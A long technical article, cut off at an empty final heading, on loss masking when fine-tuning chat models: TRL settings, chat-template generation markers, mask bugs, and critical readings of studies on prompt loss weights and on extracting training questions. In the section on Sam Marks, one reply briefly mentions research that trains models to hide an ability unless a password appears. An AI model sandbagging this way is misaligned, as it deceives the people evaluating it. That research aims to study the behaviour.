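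Raschka advises against searching for a string such as "assistant", because the same word can occur inside a message. If a user pastes an old chat log into a question, the search may mistake part of the question for the assistant's reply. The tokenizer can also split the marker differently depending on the text before it. The old TRL guide shows this with Llama 2 and the marker "### Assistant:". On its own, the marker becomes four tokens, and the first contains all three hash signs. After a line break in a conversation, it becomes five, because the hash signs are split across two tokens. The search then finds nothing and the program stops with an error. The guide fixes this by tokenizing the marker with a line break in front and removing the extra tokens.

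TRL no longer has the class, according to the reply in the forum thread. An AI model had recommended it to the user who started the thread as the way to mask questions. The current documentation, for version 1.12.0, describes two settings instead: `completion_only_loss` for files of prompts and completions, and `assistant_only_loss` for lists of messages.

For assistant_only_loss to work, the template needs the instructions "generation" and "endgeneration" around the part that renders the assistant's words. These markers add no text to the string. Hugging Face's software uses them to return a list with a one for each token between the markers and a zero for every other token.

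Qwen3-8B's chat template had no generation markers, and a contributor proposed adding them. In the contributor's test, a 35-token conversation with two short exchanges, the mask was all zeros before the change. After it, 13 tokens had ones: five from the text of the assistant's two replies, two end-of-turn tokens, the two line breaks after them, and four tokens of an empty reasoning block that the template had put before the last reply but not the first. A developer might reasonably exclude that block from the loss if the application supplies it in use.

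The Qwen team declined the change. They wrote that the tokens an assistant generates and the tokens that should count in training "are not necessarily the same concept." For example, one developer might mask the reasoning, and another might train on system messages. The team wanted the training software to control which tokens count. They also objected that the generation markers are a Hugging Face extension that other template software may not support.

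TRL now supplies the markers for many models. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* lists the model families that have a patched training template in the library, including Llama 3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss and Qwen3.5. But in another forum thread, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a user got an error when applying the setting to Qwen3.5-4B-Base. The model can also read images, and TRL doesn't support assistant-only loss for such models. The user was training on text alone, and the error disappeared once they passed the text tokenizer to the trainer explicitly.

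Another approach replaces the template with ordinary code, called a renderer, that turns messages into tokens and turns the model's tokens back into messages. Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026) is one such library. Whoever writes the rendering code knows which tokens come from which message, so nobody has to search the string afterwards. But Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* points out that every new model needs its own hand-written renderer, and someone has to update it when the template changes.

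### When the mask goes wrong

If the end-of-turn token carries no loss, a model that has not already learned to stop will finish its answer, then write the marker for a user message and the user's next question. The developer sees replies that reach the length limit or contain both sides of a conversation. This can happen even when the mask seems right. The old TRL guide warns against using the end token as padding, since the model may then fail to learn when to stop. Training code that excludes every token with the padding ID from the loss would exclude the real end-of-turn tokens too. The problem can also occur when the template ends a turn with one token and the software treats a different one as the end. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Hugging Face tells developers to set the end token by hand so that the two match.

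If the loss mask is all zeros, the model learns nothing. Verma ran into this with Qwen3.5, whose default chat template lacks the generation markers. Depending on the version of TRL, the program either stopped with an error or trained on no tokens, and he warns that the loss curve can still look plausible. One possible reason is that Hugging Face's trainer by default filters undefined values out of the loss it reports. The clearest sign of the problem is that the model behaves exactly as it did before training.

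The opposite fault, a mask that keeps everything, is harder to notice because the model still learns. The user in the first forum thread printed the labels for one example and found that none of the 61 was −100, although 34 belonged to the system message, the user's question and the markers before the answer. The data were a list of messages, and the user hadn't set TRL to train only on the assistant's messages. A developer can also lose the mask after preparing the data correctly, by passing TRL a function that joins each prompt and completion into one string. The library then no longer has a record of where the completion starts.

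Truncation can remove the response, because TRL by default keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each example and the response comes at the end. Raschka's example of a 1,000-token prompt and a 50-token response would lose its last 26 tokens, more than half of the response, including the end-of-turn token. With a prompt longer than 1,024 tokens, none of the response would be left to train on. Only examples over the limit are cut, so a developer who looks at a few short ones will miss the problem. In a training set of agents' transcripts, most examples may be too long.

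The template used in deployment can also differ from the one used in training. Verma describes an agent that learned to write tool calls in one syntax while the software serving it expected another, so the calls looked reasonable but the server could not read them. Tests run in the training software won't reveal this, so he recommends sending one real request through the whole system before release. A single template can also cause a mismatch. According to the TRL documentation, Qwen3's standard template puts an empty reasoning block before a tool call when the call is the last message, but omits the block once the tool's result follows. A training record always contains the result, so the model would learn to write the call without the block. TRL's patched template keeps the block in both cases.

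### Checking the mask before training

A developer can find most of these faults by inspecting one real batch after the software has applied the template, truncation and mask. Raschka prints four aligned rows showing the positions, the tokens, the labels, and whether each position counts in the loss. The forum reply suggests turning the tokens that count back into text. For the Oslo conversation, that text should contain the call to get_weather, the final answer and two end-of-turn tokens, but not the question or the weather report.

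Verma turns the same checks into tests that stop the program if they fail. The mask must be as long as the token sequence and contain at least one 1. Every tool result must have a weight of 0, and every tool call must have a weight of 1. He also builds the mask while assembling the conversation, recording who wrote each piece as he adds it, so he doesn't have to work it out afterwards. Because truncation affects only some examples, a developer should also count how many examples in the whole dataset have no trainable tokens or lack a trainable end-of-turn token.

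None of these tests shows whether the model stops properly or whether the server can parse its calls. To check that, the developer has to let the model write freely and read the output. A low training loss is not enough, because the loss is also low when the mask counts a lot of predictable template text toward it.

### Training on whole transcripts by mistake

Sam Marks, who supervises research projects in AI alignment (how to make AI systems behave as intended), says that training on whole transcripts is by far the most common mistake he sees in the field's experiments. He finds it in almost every project he supervises. Researchers fine-tune a model on example chats to teach it a particular behaviour, but they forget to mask the user's messages.

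In Marks's example, a user asks for a joke and the assistant refuses to joke. The user replies "Good one", and the assistant refuses to recognize sarcasm as well. A researcher wants to teach the model these two refusals. Without a mask, the model also learns that users ask for jokes and answer refusals with sarcasm. If the model later behaves oddly, the researcher can't tell whether the refusals or the new expectations about users caused it.

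Training without a mask also confounds comparisons between models. Suppose a researcher trains two models on the same replies but gives one a much longer system prompt. That model has a larger share of its loss on text unrelated to the behaviour, so the two models differ in how strongly they learned the replies as well as in what the prompt told them.

Other researchers have described such effects in reply to Marks. One noticed that someone had made the mistake when an interpretability tool, which examines a model's internal computations, showed that the model had unusually strong expectations about the user before the user had written anything. Another trains models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and finds that masking everything except the assistant's text makes it easier to teach this without damaging the model's other abilities. This researcher suggests that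 irrelevant tokens may use up limited capacity, since many such experiments train only a small set of added parameters. The researcher also suggests that the model may memorize the system prompt word for word, because the same one often appears in many transcripts.

These reports come from practical experience, without controlled comparisons. Someone replying to Marks questioned whether the mistake does harm in general, since related side tasks often improve a model, and Shi and colleagues reported gains from training on prompts. Marks answered that he was thinking mainly of research, and that he would be mildly surprised if the mistake often caused strange effects in ordinary commercial use. He does know of one commercial case. In 2021, a friend's customer-service model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment during a demo for a potential customer, and the friend eventually worked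 out that a user had once said it to the model.

Even if training on the user's messages improves a model, it changes what an experiment measures. A researcher who has only the finished model can look for signs of this by giving it the marker that opens a user message and letting it continue. If it writes requests like those in the training data, and the model before fine-tuning does not, the user's messages probably carried loss.

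## Does training on the instructions as well as the responses help?

Some researchers deliberately train on the user's messages and report better models, though Sam Marks treats this as a mistake. The reported gains are most believable when a dataset has few examples or when its responses are much shorter than its prompts. On ordinary chat data the results conflict, and the largest comparison so far supports training on prompts less strongly than its headline suggests.

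### What a small weight amounts to

OpenAI's fine-tuning service used to let developers set the prompt loss weight, with a default of 0.01. Its documentation described the setting as a way to steady training when responses are short, and suggested a lower weight when prompts are extremely long so that the model wouldn't concentrate on learning to write prompts. OpenAI removed the setting in January 2024, along with an old version of the service, for unknown reasons. Huerta-Enochian and Ko looked for studies testing OpenAI's explanation and found none. The few researchers who had reported their weights disagreed. One group found that 0 worked best, and another got better results from 0.5 than from 0.1.

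A weight of 0.01 looks negligible, but its effect depends on the lengths of the prompt and the response. Let $w$ be the prompt loss weight and $r$ the length ratio (response tokens divided by prompt tokens). For every prompt token, which carries a weight of $w$, the data contain $r$ response tokens with a weight of 1. The prompt's share of the total weight is therefore

$$\text{share}=\frac{w}{w+r}$$

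The table applies this formula to the three datasets in Huerta-Enochian and Ko's main experiment. The percentages are calculated from the paper's token counts and do not appear in the paper itself. In the dataset with short responses, the average example has about 179 prompt tokens and 15 response tokens.

| Prompt loss weight | Short responses (ratio 0.08) | Alpaca (ratio 3.27) | Cleaned Alpaca (ratio 7.83) |
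|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.242 | 75% | 7% | 3% |
| 1 | 92% | 23% | 11% |

With short responses, OpenAI's old default already gives the prompt a ninth of the total weight. The prompt and the response count equally when $w$ equals $r$, about 0.08 here, so a weight of 0.1 gives the prompt more than half. With long responses, even an unmasked prompt gets only 11%. The same range of weights therefore changes the training a lot on one dataset and very little on another. The prompt's share of the loss may be larger than its share of the weight, as it was in the Oslo calculation.

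### Datasets with short responses

Huerta-Enochian and Ko fine-tuned LLaMA 1 7B and LLaMA 2 7B on each of the three datasets with ten prompt loss weights from 0 to 1, for a total of 60 training runs. They tested every resulting model on 13 benchmarks. Four were multiple-choice, seven required short answers or translations, and two used another language model to judge longer answers.

The prompt's weight had a statistically significant effect only on the dataset with short responses. Performance there rose with the weight and then fell, and the fitted curve peaked at a weight of 0.242. For the two datasets with long responses, the statistical model did not converge properly and showed no significant relationship. This is unsurprising given the shares in the table, since no weight tried there gave the prompt more than a quarter of the total.

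The peak at 0.242 is a compromise between benchmarks whose best weights differ. On four of them, which test science questions, everyday reasoning and truthful answers, the best weights lay between 0.01 and 0.1, and the choice of weight changed scores by less than two percentage points. On the two benchmarks with long answers, scores rose by about twenty points as the weight increased to nearly 1. Scores on a second test of truthfulness also rose with the weight, and the six translation benchmarks showed no clear trend. Before fitting the curve, the researchers rescaled each benchmark so that its worst score became 0 and its best became 1, which made a two-point spread count as much as a twenty-point one. A developer who cares about one kind of task has little reason to choose 0.242.

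On the seven benchmarks with a visible trend, the models trained on the short dataset with full masking (a weight of 0 on the instructions) were almost always the worst. At their best weights, the models trained on short responses beat those trained on long responses on the four question-answering benchmarks.

The results on the short dataset are harder to interpret because of how Huerta-Enochian and Ko made it. They took the cleaned Alpaca data, in which a short instruction precedes a long answer, and reversed most examples, so that the model receives an AI's answer and has to write the instruction that produced it. They call this prompt inversion. In one example, the new prompt contains a paragraph explaining that South Korea's president changes every five years, and the new response is "Who is the President of South Korea?"

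After inversion, the prompt contains the assistant's original answer, and the response is a user's question. Masking the prompt therefore removes the loss from nearly all the assistant-style text, while unmasking it trains the model on the long answers that ordinary fine-tuning would have used. This probably explains much of the twenty-point gain on the benchmarks that ask for long answers. Huerta-Enochian and Ko similarly suggest that the model can learn patterns of generation from the prompt. In a more typical dataset with short responses, the prompt would be a document or a customer's complaint, and learning to write it might not help the assistant.

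The researchers ran every setting once, with the same random seed, because early experiments had shown little variation between runs. Relying on a single run is a serious problem when the difference is two points, but a minor one when it is twenty. They later repeated the design on two other datasets, with and without inversion, and added Llama 3 8B. They judged the trends by eye. The inverted versions (length ratios of 0.18 and 0.16) seemed to show the same rise and fall, while the original versions (1.77 and 0.83) showed a weaker and generally rising trend.

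Shi and colleagues tested datasets whose short responses did not come from inversion. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets to compare ordinary masking with their unmasked loss, which covers everything except the template's tokens. They measured two main outcomes. The first was the AlpacaEval 1.0 score, the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 prefers a model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The second was the average score on 18 conventional tests of knowledge, reasoning, translation, coding and safety.

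The table lists the datasets by the ratio of response length to instruction length. Shi and colleagues use the inverse ratio, so their figure for the first row is 26, not 0.04.

| Dataset | Length ratio | AlpacaEval, masked | AlpacaEval, unmasked | 18 tests, masked | 18 tests, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 0.04 | 4.42 | 9.78 | 47.18 | 47.84 |
| Less Tydiqa | 0.17 | 5.12 | 10.10 | 48.21 | 48.70 |
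| Less BBH ICL | 0.31 | 36.20 | 44.15 | 48.28 | 49.15 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 3k | 1.55 | 13.42 | 15.11 | 46.58 | 48.95 |
| Alpagasus Alpaca 5k | 1.76 | 16.29 | 19.52 | 45.29 | 47.47 |
| Alpagasus Dolly 9k | 3.37 | 21.54 | 30.77 | 45.54 | 48.00 |
| LIMA | 10.61 | 33.06 | 32.94 | 48.79 | 49.60 |

The paper's headline improvement of more than 100% comes from the first row, where the unmasked model still won fewer than 10% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta made from the same base model, scored 79.04. Responses in the first row's dataset average eight tokens, so it is a poor choice for teaching a model to write full answers. Unmasking the prompts helped, but a developer would gain far more by changing the data.

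On the conventional tests, the model averaged 49.32 before fine-tuning. Masked fine-tuning lowered this average on all seven datasets, while unmasked fine-tuning lowered it less on six and raised it on the seventh, LIMA. Most of the gain from unmasking on these tests therefore came from a smaller drop below the original score. Unmasking also lowered some scores relative to masking. For instance, the average for safety and helpfulness fell from 47.74 to 44.62 on the Alpaca subset and from 55.35 to 52.55 on Less MMLU Chat.

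### Long responses and small datasets

The two studies disagree about long responses. Huerta-Enochian and Ko concluded that developers can safely ignore the prompt loss weight when responses are longer than prompts. But Shi and colleagues report their largest AlpacaEval gain in points, from 21.54 to 30.77, with Dolly 9k, whose responses are more than three times as long as its prompts. The three datasets with moderately long responses also had the largest gains on the 18 conventional tests, at 2.2 to 2.5 points.

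The number of examples may account for part of the disagreement. The original Alpaca dataset has about 52,000 examples, while Dolly 9k has 9,229. Shi and colleagues tested this by drawing samples of 1,000 to 35,000 examples from Tülu V2, a collection of about 326,000. They kept the length ratio near 0.1, and the benefit of unmasking grew as the samples became smaller. Because all the samples came from one collection, this is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated datasets.

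Small datasets don't always benefit from unmasking. LIMA has only 1,030 examples, yet training on its prompts as well as its responses didn't improve AlpacaEval scores. Its responses are so long that the prompts supply only 9% of the tokens, so the masked and unmasked losses are nearly the same. A small dataset seems to benefit only if its prompts contain enough text to affect training. Dolly 9k meets that condition, with 23% of its tokens in prompts, but the original Alpaca data in Huerta-Enochian and Ko's study had nearly the same share and showed no significant effect. The studies also used different tests and judges, so dataset size may not fully explain the difference.

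Chatterjee and colleagues report a correlation in the opposite direction from the other two studies. In their experiments, the best prompt weight tended to be higher when the responses were longer relative to the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.50. But they calculated it from only three training datasets, and a rank correlation of three values without ties can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Their result is the weakest positive one possible, and a random ordering would give 0.5 or more half the time. The correlation is therefore almost no evidence about whether long responses call for a higher weight.

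### Is ordinary masking ever the best choice?

Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments and made the strongest claim, that ordinary masking is "never the optimal choice". They gave the prompt and the response separate weights, each set to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, and left out the case where both are 0. They tried the remaining 35 settings on five models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-8B, and three datasets (LIMA, cleaned Alpaca and a sample of 150,000 examples from Tülu V2), which produced 525 fine-tuned models.

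They then averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks. MMLU and BBH test knowledge and reasoning, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can verify, and AlpacaEval and MT-Bench use another language model as the judge. For each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the best of the 35 settings scored higher than ordinary masking, by 6.55% on average.

The gains varied widely around the average. Six cases gained more than 10%, and the other nine gained about 4% or less. The median gain, calculated from the scores in the paper, is 2.6%. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on cleaned Alpaca, from 53.24 to 64.02, with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a response weight of 0.4.

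#### The best of 35 settings

These gains are inflated because the researchers picked the best of 35 settings by its score on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain. The highest of 35 scores will usually beat the score of a setting named in advance, even if all the settings are equally good and differ only by luck. If luck alone moves a score by about one point (one standard deviation), the best of 35 independent scores would be about two points above the average. Ordinary masking averaged about 44 points in this experiment, so a gain of nearly 5% would appear with no real difference between the settings. The one-point figure is an assumption, as the paper gives no direct estimate of how much repeated runs vary.

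The finding that ordinary masking never came first is also weaker than it sounds. A setting that was exactly as good as the others would win any one case with probability 1/35. It would miss first place in all 15 cases with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{34}{35}\right)^{15}\approx 0.65$$

An average setting would have about a two in three chance of being "never optimal" in the 15 cases. This calculation is not in the paper, and it treats the cases as independent. The result does show that ordinary masking isn't much better than the other settings, since a clearly superior setting would have been optimal in several cases.

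Counting how often each prompt weight wins is a fairer way to use the 525 models. Chatterjee and colleagues also looked at the five benchmarks separately, which gives 75 comparisons. The best prompt weight was 0 in 32 of them (43%) and above 0 in the other 43. They take the 43 wins as a strong sign that ignoring prompts is suboptimal. But only 5 of the 35 settings (14%) have a prompt weight of 0, so those settings would have won only about 11 times if winners were random.

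In the paper, the best prompt weight was from 0 to 0.6 in 61 comparisons, including 29 where it was 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and it was 0.8 or 1 in the other 14. The table compares these counts with the share of the grid that each group of weights occupies. The grid shares are again simple arithmetic, not the researchers' own figures.

| Prompt weight | Share of the 35 settings | Share of the 75 wins |
|---|---|---|
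| 0 | 14% | 43% |
| 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 | 51% | 39% |
| 0.8 or 1 | 34% | 19% |

A prompt weight of 0 won at least as often as any other. The comparisons are not independent, because the same models appear in all five benchmarks, and the counts do not show how narrow each win was. Still, based on these data, 0 would be the best choice when the model and task are unknown.

The evidence for lowering the response weight has a similar problem. Chatterjee and colleagues stress that a response weight of 1 was best in only 18 of the 75 comparisons, or 24%. But 17% of the settings in the grid use that weight, so it won more than its share. They also report that response weights between 0.4 and 1 won 73% of the time, but those weights cover 69% of the grid. Their advice to use a moderate-to-high response weight is therefore close to what they would have given if the winners had been random.

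#### Settings that may be duplicates

Many of the 35 settings may amount to the same training. Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam or AdamW, which divide each gradient by the size of recent ones, so halving the whole loss leaves each step about the same. Only the ratio of the prompt weight to the response weight would then matter, and a model trained with weights of 0.2 on the prompt and 0.4 on the response would learn almost exactly what it would learn with 0.4 and 0.8.

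Shi and colleagues used AdamW. Chatterjee and colleagues report their learning rate, batch size and weight decay but not their optimizer. If they also used a variant of Adam, their 35 settings amount to only 21 different ratios, and all five settings with a prompt weight of 0 are ordinary masking. Settings with the same ratio would still not match exactly, because a small constant in Adam's formula and any limit on the size of the gradient can make them differ, and parallel hardware can add random differences.

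For Mistral-7B on Tülu V2, the best setting had a prompt weight of 0, so its gain over ordinary masking didn't come from training on prompts. The two settings differed only in response weight. The best setting scored 64.69 against 63.69, which the paper reports as a gain of 1.57%. With AdamW, that one-point difference would be mostly luck and would give a rough idea of the noise. With an optimizer that takes steps in proportion to the gradient, the lower response weight would act like a lower learning rate.

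Luck of this size cannot explain the largest gains, such as Mistral-7B's eleven points on cleaned Alpaca. The winning weights, 0.6 for the prompt and 0.4 for the response, amount to a prompt loss weight of 1.5, which is outside the range that Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested. Even so, with their length ratio of 7.83 for cleaned Alpaca, the prompt would supply only about 16% of the total weight. That could be enough to produce the gain, or the run with ordinary masking could have gone unusually badly. Repeating both runs several times would show which explanation is right.

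#### After further training

Chatterjee and colleagues provide a partial check on the selection problem. They trained all 525 models further with direct preference optimization (DPO). The average gain over ordinary masking was 8.01% when they again picked the best of the 35 settings after DPO, but 2.44% when they kept the settings that had been best before it.

The smaller figure is more informative because the researchers chose the weights before seeing the new scores. It is still somewhat optimistic, because a model that scored well by luck in the first stage keeps some of that advantage in the second, and both stages used the same benchmarks. A proper test would choose the weights on one set of tasks and measure the gain on another.

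#### Training only on prompts

The grid also includes models trained with a response weight of 0, which learned only to predict prompts. After training on the Tülu V2 sample, these models did better than the base model on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. On the two smaller datasets, they improved mainly on IFEval. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that prompts without answers can teach some instruction-following.

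The loss in these runs excluded the assistant's answers, so the improvement must have come from training on the prompts, which changes the same parameters the model uses to write answers. Some prompts contain worked examples, which may have shown the model what an answer looks like. Learning the usual form of a request may also have helped the model recognise one in a test. The experiment does not separate these possibilities. The failure on AlpacaEval makes sense because that benchmark judges the quality of complete answers, which the models had never been trained to write.

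### A test in African languages

Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*, compared masked and unmasked prompts in languages where the model is weak. Pretraining data contains far less Yoruba than English, so training on even a user's question might teach the model some Yoruba. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30,000 school mathematics problems in nine languages, with problems and solutions written by GPT-4o. They tested it on 250 translated questions per language.

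The unmasked model answered 39.4% of the questions correctly on average, and the masked model 38.7%. Without English and French, the averages were 31.8% and 29.7%. The table gives the results for each language.

| Language | Prompts unmasked | Prompts masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 25.6 | 19.6 | +6.0 |
| Igbo | 22.0 | 23.6 | −1.6 |
| Hausa | 32.4 | 32.8 | −0.4 |
| Swahili | 54.4 | 50.8 | +3.6 |
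| Zulu | 24.0 | 21.6 | +2.4 |
| English | 65.6 | 69.2 | −3.6 |
| French | 51.6 | 53.2 | −1.6 |

Unmasking the instructions helped in three languages and hurt in four. The losses in English and French fit the idea that unmasking helps most in the languages a model knows least, but the losses in Igbo and Hausa do not. More than half of the net gain in the African languages comes from Yoruba.

With 250 questions, an accuracy near 22% has a standard error of about 2.6 points from the choice of questions alone, and the error on a difference between two models can be larger. The six-point gain in Yoruba is therefore suggestive, and the overall difference of 0.7 points is well within the noise. Ogundepo and colleagues report one score per setting. They call the advantage slight in their discussion, but state more firmly in their introduction that masking gives worse performance. They left the prompts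 unmasked in all later experiments, so the much higher scores they reached with more and better data, up to 57.7% on average, do not show whether masking helps.

### Why training on prompts might help

#### Steadier training

OpenAI said that a small prompt loss weight stabilizes training when responses are short. This is plausible because a batch with few response tokens gives a noisy estimate of the loss, and the prompts add many more to average over. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tested the explanation by measuring how much the training loss fluctuated within every five steps, relative to its mean.

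Fluctuation in the loss rose sharply when the instruction weight went from 0 to a small value, then fell slowly and was lowest at a weight of 1. If a steadier loss caused the improvement, the best results should have come at 1, but on four benchmarks scores were clearly declining there, and the best weights were between 0.01 and 0.1. Models trained with a weight of 0.01 also did much better than models trained with 0, although the loss fluctuated about as much in both.

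This is good evidence against OpenAI's explanation, though the training loss is an imperfect measure. It is a weighted average that counts the prompt more as the prompt weight rises. In the short dataset, a weight of 1 averages over about 13 times as many tokens as a weight of 0, so the curve would probably be smoother even if the model learned to respond in exactly the same way. Measuring the fluctuation of the response loss alone would be a fairer test.

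#### Staying close to the pretrained model

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model gained in pretraining, and a loss on prompts might limit the damage because it resembles the pretraining loss. Huerta-Enochian and Ko measured how far fine-tuning moved the parameters from their pretrained values. On the short dataset, the parameters moved much less when the prompt loss weight was between 0.0005 and 0.1 than when it was lower or higher. The best weights for the four question-answering benchmarks were in that range.

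The match suggests a cause but does not establish it. The researchers also trained models with masked or fully unmasked prompts while penalizing distance from the pretrained parameters. If closeness explained the results, this penalty should have worked about as well as a fractional weight. But on their rescaled average, it scored 0.812 with LLaMA 1 and 0.772 with LLaMA 2, while the best fractional weights scored 0.855 and 0.894. Three other common ways to restrain training, including dropout, also scored lower. On the plain average of the benchmark scores, though, all the methods were within 0.007 of one another for each model. The apparent advantage of prompt loss therefore depends on the rescaling, which gives small differences on some benchmarks as much influence as large ones on others.

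Shi and colleagues tried a stronger restraint on Dolly 9k, a penalty on the difference between the probabilities of the fine-tuned and pretrained models. It kept the average on the conventional tests at 49.31, compared with 49.32 for the pretrained model and 45.54 after ordinary fine-tuning. But the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the benchmark with a GPT-4 model as the opponent, dropped from 2.28 to 0.04. The model had kept its old abilities by barely learning to answer instructions. Staying close to the pretrained model helps only if the model can still learn the new behaviour. A loss on prompts may allow this better than a uniform penalty because it leaves the loss on the responses unchanged.

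#### Less overfitting

The best-supported explanation is that a loss on prompts reduces overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. Less MMLU Chat has 13,533 examples with eight-token responses, or only about 110,000 response tokens, and a model with seven billion parameters can memorize much of that. The prompts contain about 26 times as much text, so training on them makes the response tokens a small part of what the model fits.

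Shi and colleagues trained two models on LIMA, one with the instructions masked and one without, and compared their loss on responses only. The unmasked model had a higher loss on its training examples (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on new examples from Tülu V2 (1.17 against 1.32). They also had models answer their training prompts and compared the answers with the recorded ones using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences two texts share. The unmasked models matched the recorded answers less closely on all seven datasets.

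But the size of these effects does not match the size of the gains. LIMA shows less overfitting by the loss measure, yet it is the only dataset on which AlpacaEval scores did not improve. Dolly 9k had the largest AlpacaEval gain in points, but its BLEU score fell only from 61.76 to 60.61. Less BBH ICL had the largest fall in BLEU, from 60.96 to 53.94, but its AlpacaEval gain was slightly smaller than Dolly 9k's. Reduced copying may partly explain the gains, but it does not predict where unmasking will help.

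Huerta-Enochian and Ko found a similar gap. They had their models answer 10,000 prompts from the short training set, and the BLEU score stayed near 80 for all weights from 0 to about 0.1, falling only above that. At the best weights for the four question-answering benchmarks, the models had memorized the training data as thoroughly as with full masking. Less memorization can therefore explain gains only at higher weights, such as those on the long-answer benchmarks, where prompt inversion is another possible explanation. The researchers propose that small weights keep the parameters close to the pretrained model, while large weights reduce overfitting.

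A comparison with NEFTune gives the overfitting explanation some independent support. NEFTune puts no loss on the prompts, but it adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the input during fine-tuning, which makes exact memorization harder. Shi and colleagues found that after training on Dolly 9k, the model scored 31.61 on AlpacaEval with NEFTune, 30.77 with prompt loss, and 21.54 with neither method. NEFTune also did slightly better than prompt loss on the Alpaca subset, but worse on the other five datasets. If two unrelated ways of making memorization harder produce similar gains, prompt loss may help more by limiting memorization than by teaching the model the content of the prompts.

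Combining the two methods also helped. After training on Less Tydiqa, the AlpacaEval score was 10.10 with prompt loss alone, 8.35 with NEFTune alone and 23.41 with both. The gain from combining them shows that they are not exact substitutes.

#### Better understanding of instructions

Chatterjee and colleagues suggest a more specific benefit. They found that ordinary masked fine-tuning made models assign lower probabilities to the prompts in the training data, which they suspect weakens a model's understanding of instructions. With the best prompt weights, these probabilities rose for the Llama and Gemma models. The exception is Mistral-7B on Tülu V2, which scored highest with a prompt weight of 0, meaning no training on prompts. Better prediction of prompts therefore cannot be necessary for good results.

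Ogundepo and colleagues offer a version of this idea for languages that a model has rarely seen, where predicting a question also gives the model practice in the language. This version is easier to test than the general one because, if it is correct, the benefit of unmasking should shrink as a model reads more of the language before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a version of Llama with additional pretraining on African languages, but only with unmasked prompts, so their results don't show whether the benefit shrinks.

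#### What this means for long reasoning

The overfitting explanation implies that prompt loss should make little difference, as on LIMA, for models that write long reasoning before they answer. If a prompt has 179 tokens and the reasoning and answer together have 2,000, the length ratio is about 11, and a fully unmasked prompt supplies only 8% of the total weight. The responses also contain much more text to learn from, so the model is less likely to memorize them. This is an extrapolation, because none of the four studies fine-tuned a model of this kind or one with more than 13 billion parameters.

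## What does a model learn about text it is not trained to write?

A language model can still write user messages after fine-tuning that masks them from the loss. Many chat models will write a plausible user question when given only the marker that opens a user message. They probably learned most of this ability in pretraining, when the loss covered every speaker's words, and later training on the assistant's replies can strengthen or weaken it. It is less clear whether a model also remembers particular messages that it read but was never trained to predict.

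### How training on replies changes the prediction of questions

Training on the call to get_weather adjusts the parameters that process the user's question, and those parameters also determine how probable the question itself is. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, derive the effect of one small training step. Let $Q$ be the question, $A$ the answer, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\theta'$ the parameters after a step on the answer alone. Then

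$$\log p_{\theta'}(Q)\approx\log p_\theta(Q)+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(A\mid Q)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(Q)$$

The last term is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients. It is positive when making the answer more probable also makes the question more probable, and negative when it makes the question less probable. If the learning rate is 0.001, the gradients have lengths of 10 and 20, and their cosine similarity is 0.5 (all invented figures), the term is 0.1. One training step on the answer then makes the question about 11% more probable, even though the question is excluded from the loss.

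Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest how this changes during training, though they concern terminal output, not users' questions. The gradients for the agent's actions and for tool output were closely aligned at first but soon became unrelated. Early training steps on actions should therefore also improve the prediction of tool output, and later steps should have no consistent effect. But the formula holds only for small steps, and hundreds of steps in unrelated directions can weaken an ability that the loss does not maintain, as seems to have happened in their action-only model.

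Masked fine-tuning also made the Tülu V2 prompts that Chatterjee and colleagues examined less probable. The responses, which were the only text counted in the loss, barely changed in probability except in Mistral-7B.

Barbero and colleagues found the opposite in Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained from Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. This kind of training makes the model's own sampled answers more or less likely according to a reward, and puts no loss on the questions. The model nevertheless became more likely to generate many of the 142,770 training questions, and the probability of some rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. A question should turn up about once in 100 billion samples at the first probability and about once in 100,000 at the second. The researchers drew 100,000 samples from this model.

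The two findings can both be true. Chatterjee and colleagues averaged over a varied collection of prompts, while Barbero and colleagues counted how many questions passed given thresholds in a dataset where many questions resemble one another. The cause of the rise is unknown. The rise may occur because worked solutions often repeat the problem, and the repeated words count in training as part of the answer, but the researchers did not test this.

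### Writing a user's question from the marker alone

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a chat model's ability to write the user's side of a conversation to produce training data. The method gives the model its template up to the point where the user's message would begin, and the model continues with a question. When the model produces a token that ends the message, the method puts the question into the complete template and has the same model answer it. This requires no example questions or instructions.

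Two sizes of Llama-3-Instruct generated 4 million questions with answers. More than half of the larger model's questions were requests for information, and the rest included requests for creative writing, advice, plans and mathematics, much like the requests of real users. Llama-3-8B-Base, fine-tuned on this data, did about as well on some tasks as Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Xu and colleagues note that the method works even on models whose developers masked the instructions in training. They suggest that such models have an implicit memory of how instructions are distributed, but leave the question to future research. Pretraining alone could explain the basic result. A base model has been trained on many questions, and Llama 3's opening marker contains the ordinary word "user", which helps the model predict what follows even if fine-tuning never trained it to continue from there. Meta has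 not published its fine-tuning data, so outsiders can't check whether any of the generated questions came from it.

Models are worse at writing the user's messages later in a conversation. When Xu and colleagues asked for a follow-up question, the models, especially the smaller one, sometimes stopped writing as the user, so the researchers added a system prompt to keep them in that role.

### Training on the user's turns

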